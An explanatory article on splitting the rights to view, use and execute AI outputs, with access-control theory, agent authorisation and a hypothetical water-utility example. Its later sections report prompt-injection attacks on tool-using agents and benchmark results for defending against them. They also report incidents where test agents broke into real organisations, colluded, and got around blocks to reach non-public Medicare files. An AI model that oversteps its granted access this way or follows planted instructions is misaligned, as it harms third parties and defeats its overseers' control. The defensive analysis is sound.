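# Tiered authorisation of AI actions: the rights to view, use and execute

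## Viewing, using and executing: the three rights

Under tiered authorisation of AI actions, an institution decides who may see an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output, who may rely on it, and who or what may turn it directly into an action. The output might be a hospital system's warning that two drugs interact badly, or a utility system's recommended setting for a pump. The answers often differ, so a nurse may be allowed to read the drug warning but not to change the prescription, and the software that issued the warning may not be allowed to change it either.

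A *representation* is an AI output that stands for a state of the world or for a proposed action. Forecasts, risk scores and recommended settings are all representations. So is a digital twin, a computer model of a physical thing that stays up to date from the thing's own data and, in the strict sense, can send commands back to it. A *principal* is anyone or anything that can hold rights: a person, an organisation, a service (a program that runs without a user at the keyboard) or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and calls tools to complete a task. Principals can hold three rights over a representation:

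- A **view right** is permission to see it.
- A **use right** is permission to rely on it as information for a stated purpose.
- An **execute right** is permission to turn it into an action that changes something outside the model.

No standard defines these three tiers under these names. Established schemes cover much of the same ground but divide it differently.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a water utility runs a model of a reservoir and the pump that fills it. The model estimates the water level at 3.1 m, within the allowed range of 2.0 to 4.5 m. It also forecasts that evening demand will lower the level, and it recommends raising the pump's speed from 60% to 75% for 40 minutes. The estimate, the forecast and the recommended setting are three representations, and the utility can grant rights over each separately.

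| Principal | May view | May use it for | May execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Estimate, forecast and recommendation | Running the pumping station | Changes to pump speed |
| Maintenance contractor | Current pump speed and any planned change | Deciding when it is safe to work on the pump | Nothing |
| Planning analyst | Totals, without individual customers' records | Estimating future demand | Nothing |
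| AI agent | Estimate and forecast | Preparing a recommendation | Nothing yet; it may put forward a proposal |

A proposal here is a fully specified action that nobody has carried out yet. The contractor's row shows why a narrow right can still be important. Someone with their hands near a pump needs to know that it will speed up in ten minutes, but doesn't need to see the demand forecast that explains why.

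A use right covers only its stated purpose. Permission to use consumption data to plan next year's capacity does not let an analyst pick out customers for a billing inquiry. The line between use and execution is harder to draw. Simulating the 75% setting in the model is use, because nothing outside the model changes. An operator who reads the forecast and works out her own pump speed is also using it, and her ordinary authority over the station covers what she does next. Sending the recommended setting to the pump, for example by pressing a button, is execution, because the recommendation itself becomes the action. Copying 75% from the screen by hand is a borderline case, but a sensible rule would probably treat it as execution because the result at the pump is the same.

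### What people may do, and what the AI system may do

The table covers two questions that are easy to confuse. For the operator, the contractor and the analyst, the question is what a person may do with the AI system's output. For the AI agent, the question is what the system itself may do. Answering one does not settle the other. A utility that lets its operators apply recommended settings must still decide whether the agent may apply one while the operator is out of the room. Likewise, a utility that lets the agent change the pump speed must still decide whether the contractor may see the forecast.

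Identity and authorisation are easy to confuse because an agent often works on behalf of a particular user. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, therefore separates the two. Identity links an agent's actions to a user, while authorisation determines which of those actions the agent may take alone. The paper describes three levels of independence for an agent. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them. At "approve", it makes changes and runs commands itself but needs the user's confirmation for certain kinds of action. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot.

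Under the "approve" setting, an agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt. Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always requires confirmation, because an unprompted change to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions. Submitting a workflow also always requires confirmation, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands. Permission therefore depends on both the kind of action and where it takes place, and a single label for the whole agent would hide most of this detail. An agent at the water utility would need similar rules, which might let it save a draft forecast but would bar it from changing the file that lists its permissions.

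### Models, shadows and twins

Engineers who build computer models of physical equipment already have a scheme that separates watching from acting. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, reviewed the literature on digital twins in factories, found no common understanding of the term, and sorted the publications by how closely the digital object is integrated with the physical one. The scheme has three categories, and *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) restates them by the direction in which data flow automatically:

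- In a *digital model*, no data flow automatically either way. A computer-aided design drawing of a car is an example.
- In a *digital shadow*, data flow automatically from the physical thing to the digital object, as they do to the dashboard that displays a car's speed and mileage.
- In a *digital twin*, data also flow automatically back, so that a change in the digital object brings about a change in the physical one.

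At the utility, a hydraulic model that an engineer updates by hand from last month's readings would be a digital model. A screen that updates automatically from the level sensor would be a digital shadow. The system becomes a digital twin once the software can send the 75% setting to the pump automatically. Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications about true twins and more about models and shadows.

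The scheme matches the three rights only partly, with models and shadows for viewing and use, and twins for execution, because it describes data flow rather than permission. A connection to the pump may exist that nobody has permission to use. Liu and David (2026), in *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid*, take up David and Bork's distinction between a twin's ability to act and its liberty to act. A *human-supervised* twin can control the physical system but is not allowed to. A *human-actuated* twin lacks the automated means of control and relies on people instead, for example by issuing work orders. In both cases the pump speeds up only after a person steps in, but the utility could let a supervised twin act on its own by changing a rule, whereas an actuated twin would need new equipment.

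An institution that wants to withhold execution can therefore either forbid the use of the return path or leave the path out. High-security sites tend to leave it out. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), one-way shadows are typical of nuclear facilities cut off from outside networks. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), a study of computing work spread over several sites, keeps the word "twin" but builds only a shadow, on the grounds that cybersecurity makes it highly unlikely that a twin could control the system. Unlike a prohibition, a missing path can't be opened by a mistake in the access rules, but it also prevents automatic action where that would have been useful.

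Engineers also disagree about what has to travel along the return path. Ellwein, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model*, describe a twin as able to send instructions back to its physical counterpart. In *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), the return may consist of recommendations, corrections or control. The UK government's definition, *Digital Twin (official)* (2025), requires a twin to allow a two-way flow, but the output may be decisions or simply information about future performance. A twin may inform a control system without being an integral part of it, and the physical system must remain safe when the connection fails. In the guidance's example, a building's temperature controls have to work whether or not the twin exists, and the twin may recommend which state they run in.

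On the UK definition, the utility could own a full digital twin that has no execute right over anything. The pump's own controls would keep the reservoir between 2.0 and 4.5 m, and the twin would send them recommendations. Liu and David define a twin partly by its ability to control the physical system, so they would still want it to have the means of control. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the label "digital twin" who or what may act. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) more usefully distinguishes "prescriptive" twins, which rank and recommend possible actions without carrying any out, from "autonomous" twins, which execute control actions with minimal human supervision. In medicine, a simulation that compares doses is prescriptive, and a device that measures glucose and delivers insulin by itself is autonomous. Even sophisticated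 weather models count only as predictive, since they do nothing to change the weather.

Zhang (2026), in *Digital Twins Need Feedback*, proposes that designers write a "feedback contract" for each digital twin, naming the human or automated authority that may act. The contract would also specify the data exchanged, the acceptable delay, the uncertainty that users must see and the conditions under which the loop must stop. Zhang writes that many systems today describe their models and data but leave the channel for action implicit.

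### Four stages of automation

The other older scheme starts from the work to be done. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that a machine could take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can set a different level of automation for each class, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper proposes choosing these levels first by their effect on the people who work with the system, then by factors such as the system's reliability and how serious the consequences of its decisions could be.

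In the pumping example, the level sensor acquires the information and the model analyses it to produce the forecast. Choosing 75% for 40 minutes is action selection, and changing the motor's speed implements the action. The utility could automate the first three functions almost completely and leave the fourth to the operator, roughly as the AI agent's row in the table describes.

The scheme is useful in practice because it separates choosing an action from carrying it out. *Decision support* and *automatic control* can share every step up to the recommendation. In medication reconciliation, for example, hospital staff check a patient's medicines for discrepancies between records. A scoping review, *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, matches the three core tasks (gathering the medication history, finding discrepancies and deciding how to resolve them) to the scheme's first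 three stages. Updating the medication list or telling the care team belongs to the fourth stage, so software could do all the core work without changing any record.

The scheme also helps to decide where a person should stay. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) sorts task stages into tiers and then uses the four functions to place human or institutional judgement within them; at Tier 4, for example, the AI can take on the analysis while the principal makes the decision. (Those tiers grade the task, and have nothing to do with the three tiers of rights.)

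The three rights correspond only loosely to the four functions. A view right gives access to the results of acquisition and analysis, and often to the selected action as well. A use right allows those results to inform somebody's decision, and an execute right covers implementation. But the scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues divides labour between people and machines, so it has no obvious place for several people with different claims on the same forecast. It leaves out the contractor and the analyst, who neither run the pump nor supervise the software. A utility that based its permissions on the four functions alone could automate sensibly and still show customer data to the wrong person.

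### Whether the rights form a ladder

In several ordinary arrangements, the right to execute does not include the rights to use and view, although the word "tier" suggests that it would. The pump's controller, a small computer beside the motor, receives a speed setting and keeps the motor at it. It needs permission to carry out settings but no access to the demand forecast behind them. Withholding the forecast also helps security, because an intruder who took over the controller would find no customer data there.

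The controller does see something, because it must receive the recommended setting, which is itself a representation, before it can act. A weak version of the ladder therefore holds, since no principal can carry out a setting that never arrives. But receiving the setting does not give the controller any right to view the evidence behind it, and that evidence is usually what an institution wants to protect.

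The rights to view and use can also be granted separately. Secure processing can let an analyst query total consumption by district without seeing the individual records, so she uses the data without viewing it. A utility testing a new forecast might show it to operators for a month but forbid them to run the station by it, which gives them a right to view the forecast but not to use it.

Zhang's account of feedback shows the same independence in the design of whole systems. Let Ŝₜ be the digital counterpart's estimate of the physical state at time *t*, and oₜ a new observation. An update rule U produces the estimate, Ŝₜ = U(Ŝₜ₋₁, oₜ), and a decision rule D turns the estimate into an action, aₜ = D(Ŝₜ). At the utility, oₜ is a sensor reading, Ŝₜ is the level of 3.1 m, and aₜ is the change to 75%. A shadow has only U, so it observes and never acts. An open-loop protocol, in Zhang's terms,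 has only D, like a timer that runs the pump at 75% every evening however full the reservoir is. A twin has both. If a system can act without observing, the engineering does not require an institution to grant the corresponding permissions together.

The utility may still have good reasons to bundle some of these rights, especially for people who supervise. Article 14(4) of the European Union's AI Act lists what human overseers must be able to do, from understanding a system's limitations to stopping it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that such requirements work only if the overseer has the information and powers they presuppose. An operator who could stop the pump but could not see the level would have the power without the information. The utility can add a rule that grants her both rights so that she can supervise, but the execute right does not by definition include the view right.

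The tiers do order the rights by their consequences. Suppose the sensor has drifted and the true level is 4.4 m, not 3.1 m. Someone who only sees the wrong figure changes nothing at the reservoir. An operator who relies on it may form a bad plan, which a colleague can still catch. If the recommendation goes to the pump, water starts to move, and the reservoir may pass its upper limit of 4.5 m before anyone looks. This order holds for errors in a representation but less well for secrets, because a leaked map of the weakest points in the network could do more damage than 40 minutes of extra pumping. A grant of "top-tier access" is therefore too vague to be safe. The utility has to name each right it grants and the representation that right applies to.

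## How an access rule is written and enforced

Software can enforce an access rule only if it can compare the rule with a request and decide whether to allow the request. "Operators may adjust the pumps" is too vague because it doesn't specify which operators, which pumps or how large an adjustment. A usable rule has to name the same things that a request contains.

### One request, step by step

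When the water utility's AI agent tries to run the pump at 75% for 40 minutes, it makes a *tool call*. The language model inside the agent produces the name of a function and the values to pass to it, and ordinary software then runs the function. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission should be decided when the agent makes each call, not granted through a broad credential at the start. The paper describes a call by the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the object, the arguments, the scope of the delegated authority, the time and session, and the evidence of where the request came from.

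In this case the agent asks on behalf of the operator on shift. The operation is "execute", the object is the pump's speed, and the arguments are 75% and 40 minutes. The context includes the time of day, the agent's current task and the forecast that prompted the request. Four things then happen:

1. Authentication establishes who is asking, in this case the AI agent.
2. A *decision point* compares the request with the rules. This could be a server at head office that holds the rules for every pumping station.
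3. An *enforcement point* lets the request through or stops it, wherever the decision came from. For the pump, it could be a gateway in front of the pump's controller.
4. A log records the request, the rule that matched (or the fact that none did), the outcome and the time.

Separating the decision from its enforcement lets the utility keep one set of rules for many pumps. It also introduces a possible failure, because a gateway that never queries the decision point enforces none of the rules.

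*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires a system to check both an agent's own identity and its delegated authority at the time of the request. The log should record the two separately. An entry that reads only "speed changed to 75%" would not help anyone find out who had allowed the change, or contest it.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access rules as a matrix. Each row belongs to a *domain*, which is roughly a principal, and each column to an object. The cell A<sub>i,j</sub> holds the kinds of access that domain *i* has to object *j*, such as "read" or "write". When domain *d* tries to read file *n*, the program that manages files checks A<sub>d,n</sub> and refuses the request unless the cell contains "read".

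Apart from "owner", the words in the cells have no built-in meaning. The utility could therefore write "view", "use" and "execute" in the cells, but each word would take effect only through the program that guards the object. A dashboard can enforce "view" by withholding a forecast, and a gateway can enforce "execute" by withholding a command from the pump. No program checks what a reader concludes from a forecast on the screen, so "use" depends partly on people following the rule.

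A real matrix would be mostly empty, so systems store it in pieces. An *access control list* is stored with the object and lists the principals that may reach it. A *capability* is an unforgeable ticket for one object, held by the principal. A list stored with the pump makes it easy to see who can change the speed. Capabilities make it easier to see everything one agent can reach, which the utility would want to know quickly if the agent misbehaved.

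The matrix also records who may change it. In Lampson's rules, a domain with "owner" access to an object can give others access to it, and a "copy flag" marks the kinds of access that a holder may pass on. Without this limit, a faulty program could give its access away. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether somebody could reach a file, an auditor has to check whether that person has access now, whether they can change the file's rules, and whether they can change who may change those rules. The same checks apply to the file that lists the AI agent's permissions.

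### Why a file's permission bits do not match the three rights

Many file systems keep a small version of the matrix as a set of bits (yes-or-no settings) on each file for reading, writing and executing. These names describe what happens to the file, although they resemble viewing, using and executing a representation.

The execute bit allows a principal to run a file as a program. Running a program that calculates tomorrow's demand changes nothing at the reservoir, so it needs no execute right in the sense that matters to the utility. Sending the pump a 75% setting, however, may need only *write* permission if the controller reads its setting from a file.

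Read permission is closer to a view right, but anyone who can read a forecast can usually copy it and then use it for any purpose. The permission bit cannot restrict use to capacity planning, for example. Write permission matches none of the three rights, because it lets somebody alter a forecast that others rely on. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorised modification separately from unauthorised release, and note that an intruder can change information without seeing it. The utility therefore needs a further rule about who may alter the estimate, the forecast and the recommendation.

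File permissions can let a user run a program without reading it, an arrangement that predates AI agents by several decades. Lampson gives the example of a commercial compiler that customers may call but not read, so that its maker can charge for each statement it compiles.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder offer eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and three of them largely determine how the utility should write its rules.

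Under *least privilege*, every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Stored answers are suspect because permissions can change after a check. For example, if the operator's shift ends at 18:00, a "yes" that the gateway stored at 17:59 is out of date a minute later.

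*Fail-safe defaults* mean that the rules list what is permitted and the system refuses everything else. If the utility forgets to permit something, somebody will complain when the system refuses a proper request, whereas an omission from a list of prohibitions would let an improper request through, probably without anybody noticing.

Agents make least privilege harder to apply because they choose their own route to a goal. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of work from 2024 to 2026, therefore move the principle back to the choice of plan. Let Π<sub>q</sub>(g) be the plans that reach goal *g* with at least quality *q*, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions that the agent holds. The agent should look for a plan that satisfies

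π ∈ Π<sub>q</sub>(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

The water utility's agent might forecast demand from district totals on the utility's own computers, or it might collect every household's readings and send them to an outside analysis service. If both forecasts are accurate enough, the task does not need the second plan's extra permissions, even if that plan cannot work without them. Granting whatever the agent's plan requires can therefore grant more than the task requires. If no adequate plan fits within G, the agent can ask for a specific addition or settle for a more modest result.

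### A policy table for the pump

The utility's rules for the four principals could look like this. The limits of 80% and 60 minutes are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Rule | Principal | Operation | Object | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | View | Estimate, forecast and recommendation | On shift |
| 2 | Operator | Use | Estimate, forecast and recommendation | To run the pumping station |
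| 3 | Operator | Execute | Pump speed | On shift; at most 80%, for at most 60 minutes |
| 4 | Maintenance contractor | View | Current pump speed and planned changes | Has an open job at the station |
| 5 | Maintenance contractor | Use | Current pump speed and planned changes | To decide when it is safe to work |
| 6 | Planning analyst | View | Consumption totals | By district only |
| 7 | Planning analyst | Use | Consumption totals | To estimate future demand |
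| 8 | AI agent | View | Estimate and forecast | Has an assigned task |
| 9 | AI agent | Use | Estimate and forecast | To prepare a recommendation |
| 10 | AI agent | Propose | Pump speed | At most 80%, for at most 60 minutes |

The system refuses anything that the table does not list.

At 17:40 the AI agent asks to execute a change of pump speed to 75% for 40 minutes. The gateway confirms that the request comes from the agent, and the decision point looks for a rule that combines "AI agent" with "execute". It finds none, so the gateway refuses the request, even though 75% would have been an acceptable speed. The log records that no rule matched, and the agent receives the reason. The agent can then propose the same change under rule 10, since proposing it has no effect on the pump.

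At 17:45 the operator makes the same request. Rule 3 applies. She is on shift, the 75% setting is below the 80% limit, and 40 minutes is below the 60-minute limit, so the gateway passes the setting to the pump. If she had typed 95% by mistake, the gateway would have refused her too, because the rule depends on the arguments as well as the person.

The table gives nobody permission to change it, so the utility needs another rule for an administrator, and preferably a separate rule for whoever reviews the administrator's changes. The rules on use can only be partly enforced, because a database can require the analyst to declare a purpose before it answers a query but cannot confirm that she uses the data only for that purpose.

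### Rules by role, by attribute and by continuing use

The table mixes several ways of writing a rule. *Role-based* access control gives permissions to a role, such as operator, and people receive them by holding the role. *Attribute-based* access control uses more information. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines it as using attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation, and in some cases of the environment. For instance, "on shift" is an attribute of the operator, and the time of day is an attribute of the environment.

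Both usually settle the matter before access begins. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, objected in 2004 that classic access control then lets access continue without further checks. Their model, *usage control*, adds several elements:

- *Obligations* are things that somebody must do for access to be allowed. The operator might have to confirm that the contractor is clear of the pump.
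- *Conditions* concern the surroundings and not the particular person or object. The utility might forbid changes of speed during a power emergency.
- Checks can continue during use, so the system can withdraw permission partway through.
- Use can change the attributes on which later decisions depend. Park and Sandhu give the example of an e-book whose price comes off the reader's balance.

The difference is easiest to see with the three rights side by side.

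| Kind of rule | View | Use | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| By role | Operators may open the forecast | Planning analysts may query totals, whatever they are working on | Operators may change the speed, at any hour and to any value |
| By attribute | Operators may open the forecast while on shift | Analysts may query totals after declaring a planning purpose | Operators on shift may set up to 80% |
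| By continuing use | The forecast closes when the shift ends | Access ends when the planning project ends | Permission lapses if the reservoir nears 4.5 m |

Roles are easy to review because a manager can read a list of operators and notice a name that should not be there. But as Ibrahim and Li point out, roles alone cannot capture changing conditions such as the time or the type of device. If the utility created a separate role for every shift and purpose, it would soon have more roles than staff.

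Attributes fix much of this, provided that they are correct. If a level sensor drifts, a rule that relies on it will keep giving wrong answers. Attribute rules also have trouble enforcing a total across several agents. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they can buy two. Similarly, two agents that are each allowed an hour's pumping could overfill a reservoir with room for only one hour's water. A shared allowance can prevent this if the system checks what remains and reserves it in a single step, so that the two agents cannot both claim the last hour.

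Usage control is the best fit of the three for execution, because pumping continues after the request and the water level changes during pumping. For the right to use information, it is less complete than its name suggests. Park and Sandhu acknowledge that controlling information already handed out requires trusted software on the recipient's machine. That software cannot control a figure the analyst has written on paper. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of control "putting strings on information" and described the existing mechanisms as rare and incomplete. Labels that follow data through later processing are one attempt to improve on those mechanisms.

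### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a permission

The utility could also write "never change the pump speed without the operator's confirmation" into the agent's prompt, the text that tells a language model how to behave. This is easy to add and may well improve the agent's behaviour. But the model processes the sentence alongside everything else it reads, and small differences in wording can change its decision. A gateway that applies rule 3 returns the same result for the same request, however the model arrived at it. Ibrahim and Li consider prompt-only guardrails unreliable against *prompt injection* (malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) once an agent has powerful tools.

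Text that an agent reads can still be useful evidence. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its permission from a decision that enlarges the permission. In their example, an assistant is permitted to send a report to a partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, so the assistant can send her the report. A document it retrieves contains an instruction to copy the report to Bob as well, but the document has no authority to add a recipient. Similarly, the agent that controls the pump may learn from the maintenance log that a valve is closed, but a log entry that reads "run at full speed tonight" does not give it permission to run the pump at full speed.

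Restricting the form of an answer does not solve this problem. A workflow might accept only "yes" or "no" on whether a draft may leave the organisation. A "yes" contains little information but could release a confidential document, so the system still has to check whether the source of the answer is authorised to approve the release.

The check belongs where the effect occurs, because every route to the effect passes through that point. If only the agent's own software enforced the 80% limit, an engineer's script or another agent could send 100% straight to the controller. A gateway beside the pump would block any such command. But the gateway may have little information about why a request was made, so the utility might reasonably check the agent's task and purpose earlier and keep the hard limits at the gateway.

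Restrictions can also disappear on the way there. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that permits one summary to go to Alice, and a system that turns the policy into a credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would also deliver to Bob. They write the requirement as

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧,

where P is the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and checks that implement it, ℰ(M(P)) the effects that these allow, and ⟦P⟧ the effects that the policy permits. The mapping α translates real effects into the policy's terms. In words, the implementation may let through less than the policy permits but never more. If the utility turned rule 3 into a credential that meant only "may write to the pump controller", a setting of 100% would break this requirement even though the credential was genuine.

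### Excessive agency and labels on tools

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, lists *excessive agency* among the risks in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. The term means giving an AI system more power than its task needs, which OWASP attributes to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. A tool for changing the pump's speed has excessive functionality if it can also silence the pump's alarms. An agent that needs only the water level has excessive permissions if it logs in through an account that can also send commands. An agent has excessive autonomy if it makes high-impact changes without anyone's confirmation. Among other remedies, OWASP recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests check authorisation themselves rather than leave the decision to the language model.

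Tools do not always come with reliable labels. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to software and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, with a growing share that take actions. A tool's developer can label it as read-only or destructive. The protocol's 2025 specification treats both labels as hints and requires the connecting software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool without labels is assumed to be capable of making changes, including destructive ones, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

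These labels can help an application decide when to ask its user for confirmation. They cannot serve as permissions, because the tool's own developer supplies them and a label does not stop the tool from doing something else. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may also begin to forward data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. They propose *effect contracts*, which would list the resources a tool can access, the data it can send, the recipients and the changes it can make, so that an enforcement point could compare them with the policy. A contract that omitted an effect would make this check unreliable, as a wrong label would.

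Even an accurate "read-only" label is not enough to decide whether to allow access. A tool that returns every household's water consumption is read-only because it changes nothing, but the planning analyst still has no right to view its results.

### A policy system under test

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against written rules. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool under conditions on its arguments. In this form, rule 3 would allow the pump-speed tool to run if the speed is at most 80 and the duration at most 60. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task.

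Writing a separate policy for every task would be tedious, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and revises it as the agent gathers information. This has the same weakness as prompts, because hostile text might lead the model to write a looser policy. Progent therefore compares each revision with the old policy and requires approval if the revision would allow any new calls. Other revisions take effect automatically. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, rather than a language model.

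The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work while an attacker plants instructions in the data they read. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both as the agent and to write the policies. The paper's latest revision, from 2026, gives these results for different ways of handling revisions:

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
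|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, without revisions | 2.5% |
| Revisions, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Revisions, with every expansion refused automatically | Below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read anything an attacker could tamper with. The main figure of 1.0% comes from tests that approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. It therefore measures how well the model wrote its policies, not the guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a person reviewing them would have had few to read.

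On ASB, another benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the success rate of attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand brought the rate to zero, which suggests that someone who knows which tools to trust can still improve the defence. Progent largely preserved the agents' ability to finish their ordinary tasks on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, a cruder defence that removed whole tools and ignored their arguments blocked more useful work and stopped fewer attacks than Progent did.

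With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of cases without any added defence and in 0.5% with Progent. The relative reduction was still large, but it started from a much lower rate than 39.9%, so that baseline should not be applied to newer agents.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for covering only tool calls, which leaves an agent's written answers open to attack, and for depending on correct policies. It also warns that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. Comparing the old and new policies addresses this risk only if the approver sometimes refuses. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent does not protect written answers, and add that it cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as one that steers an agent towards a particular product.

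The AgentDojo result is mainly evidence about the right to execute. Agents could use non-sensitive, read-only tools throughout, so the test did not show whether Progent could keep a principal from seeing what it should not. The check would also miss a wrong recommendation that the agent wrote to the operator as text. At the utility, an agent that misread the sensor could still tell the operator that 75% was safe.

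### Isolation in the 2026 test incidents

Isolation is also an access rule: it allows an agent under test to reach only the test systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Also in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

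In both cases the evaluators assumed a separation that no enforcement point fully maintained. The same could happen at the utility if it tested a new agent on a simulated pump but left the agent connected to the real one. Saying in the test plan that the pump is simulated would not prevent the agent from reaching the real pump. The utility would have to remove the agent's credentials for the real gateway and block the route to it. Before the test, it should also send a harmless request along that route and confirm that the gateway refuses it.

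The incidents also involve a different danger from the one in Progent's benchmarks, where an outsider tries to mislead the agent. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to come mainly from the agents' attempts to understand how the evaluation scored them. A filter for hostile instructions would probably have missed this, but the protection from a closed network route does not depend on the agent's motive.

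## The right to view

A water utility has reason to be careful about granting view rights, even though looking at a forecast moves no water. If the utility shows a forecast to the wrong person, it can't reverse the mistake the way it can return a pump to its old speed.

### What a view exposes

A representation can reveal the data behind it. If a water utility publishes consumption by street, and a street has only two houses, each household can subtract its own use from the total to find its neighbour's.

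Viewing also exposes what the model has inferred. Suppose the model has learned that one family goes away every August, and forecasts almost no consumption at their house for nine days. The family supplied only meter readings, but anyone who opens the forecast can see when the house will probably be empty. An inference can therefore be more sensitive than any of the data it came from. Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, warn that operational data may capture sensitive behaviour by accident and lead to profiling that people never agreed to.

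Outputs that are harmless separately can also reveal restricted information when combined. The planning analyst, who may see only district totals, asks for Tuesday's total (412 m³) and then for the total without food factories (371 m³). If the district has only one food factory, she now knows that it used 41 m³. A rule that every total must cover at least 100 customers would not have prevented this, because both groups are large. Linking several systems makes such inferences easier, and Lam and colleagues note that it can re-identify people even in anonymised data.

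One defence is to add random noise to the answers. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this precise. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one customer's records, and any set S of possible answers. The randomised method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means one customer's records barely affect the answer. Privacy losses add up over repeated queries, so the system has to keep a running total and stop answering at some limit. The added noise is acceptable for planning next year's capacity, but the operator can't safely run a pump from a deliberately inexact water-level reading.

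### A read-only digital twin

Suppose the utility gives an engineering firm a read-only view of a digital twin of the whole network. The twin shows that two of the three pumps serving a hospital are out for repair, that the third has a single power supply, and that the pressure alarm has been faulty since March. Somebody has a good reason to know each fact, but an attacker who saw all three would know which cable to cut and that the utility would be slow to notice.

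The danger grows if viewers can query the twin. A person could simulate closing each valve in turn to find the one that would cut off water to the most people, without touching a real valve. A "read-only" account may well allow such simulations, even though they count as use rather than viewing. A one-way data link, which lets readings out of the control network and nothing back in, would block commands but would not prevent this disclosure.

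If the utility hides the whole twin, a contractor who doesn't know about the faulty alarm may rely on it. A narrower view is usually better. The firm could see the station where it has a job, for the days of the job, without the map of which pumps serve which buildings. The utility would also need a record of who looked at what. Lam and colleagues list weak audit mechanisms and inconsistent access control among the problems of twins that cross organisational boundaries.

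### The Medicare portal

An owner can also think an interface is read-only when it accepts commands. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare, runs this portal to give researchers and others aggregated statistics.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to a company statement quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, places the breach at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in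 eastern Australia. (It was still 18 June in the United States, which may explain the earlier date in some reports.) The agent had just tried and failed to reach non-public data at another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

The agent then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Visitors to the page had permission to view statistics but not to run commands. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system had refused the agent and the agent had found a way around the blocks.

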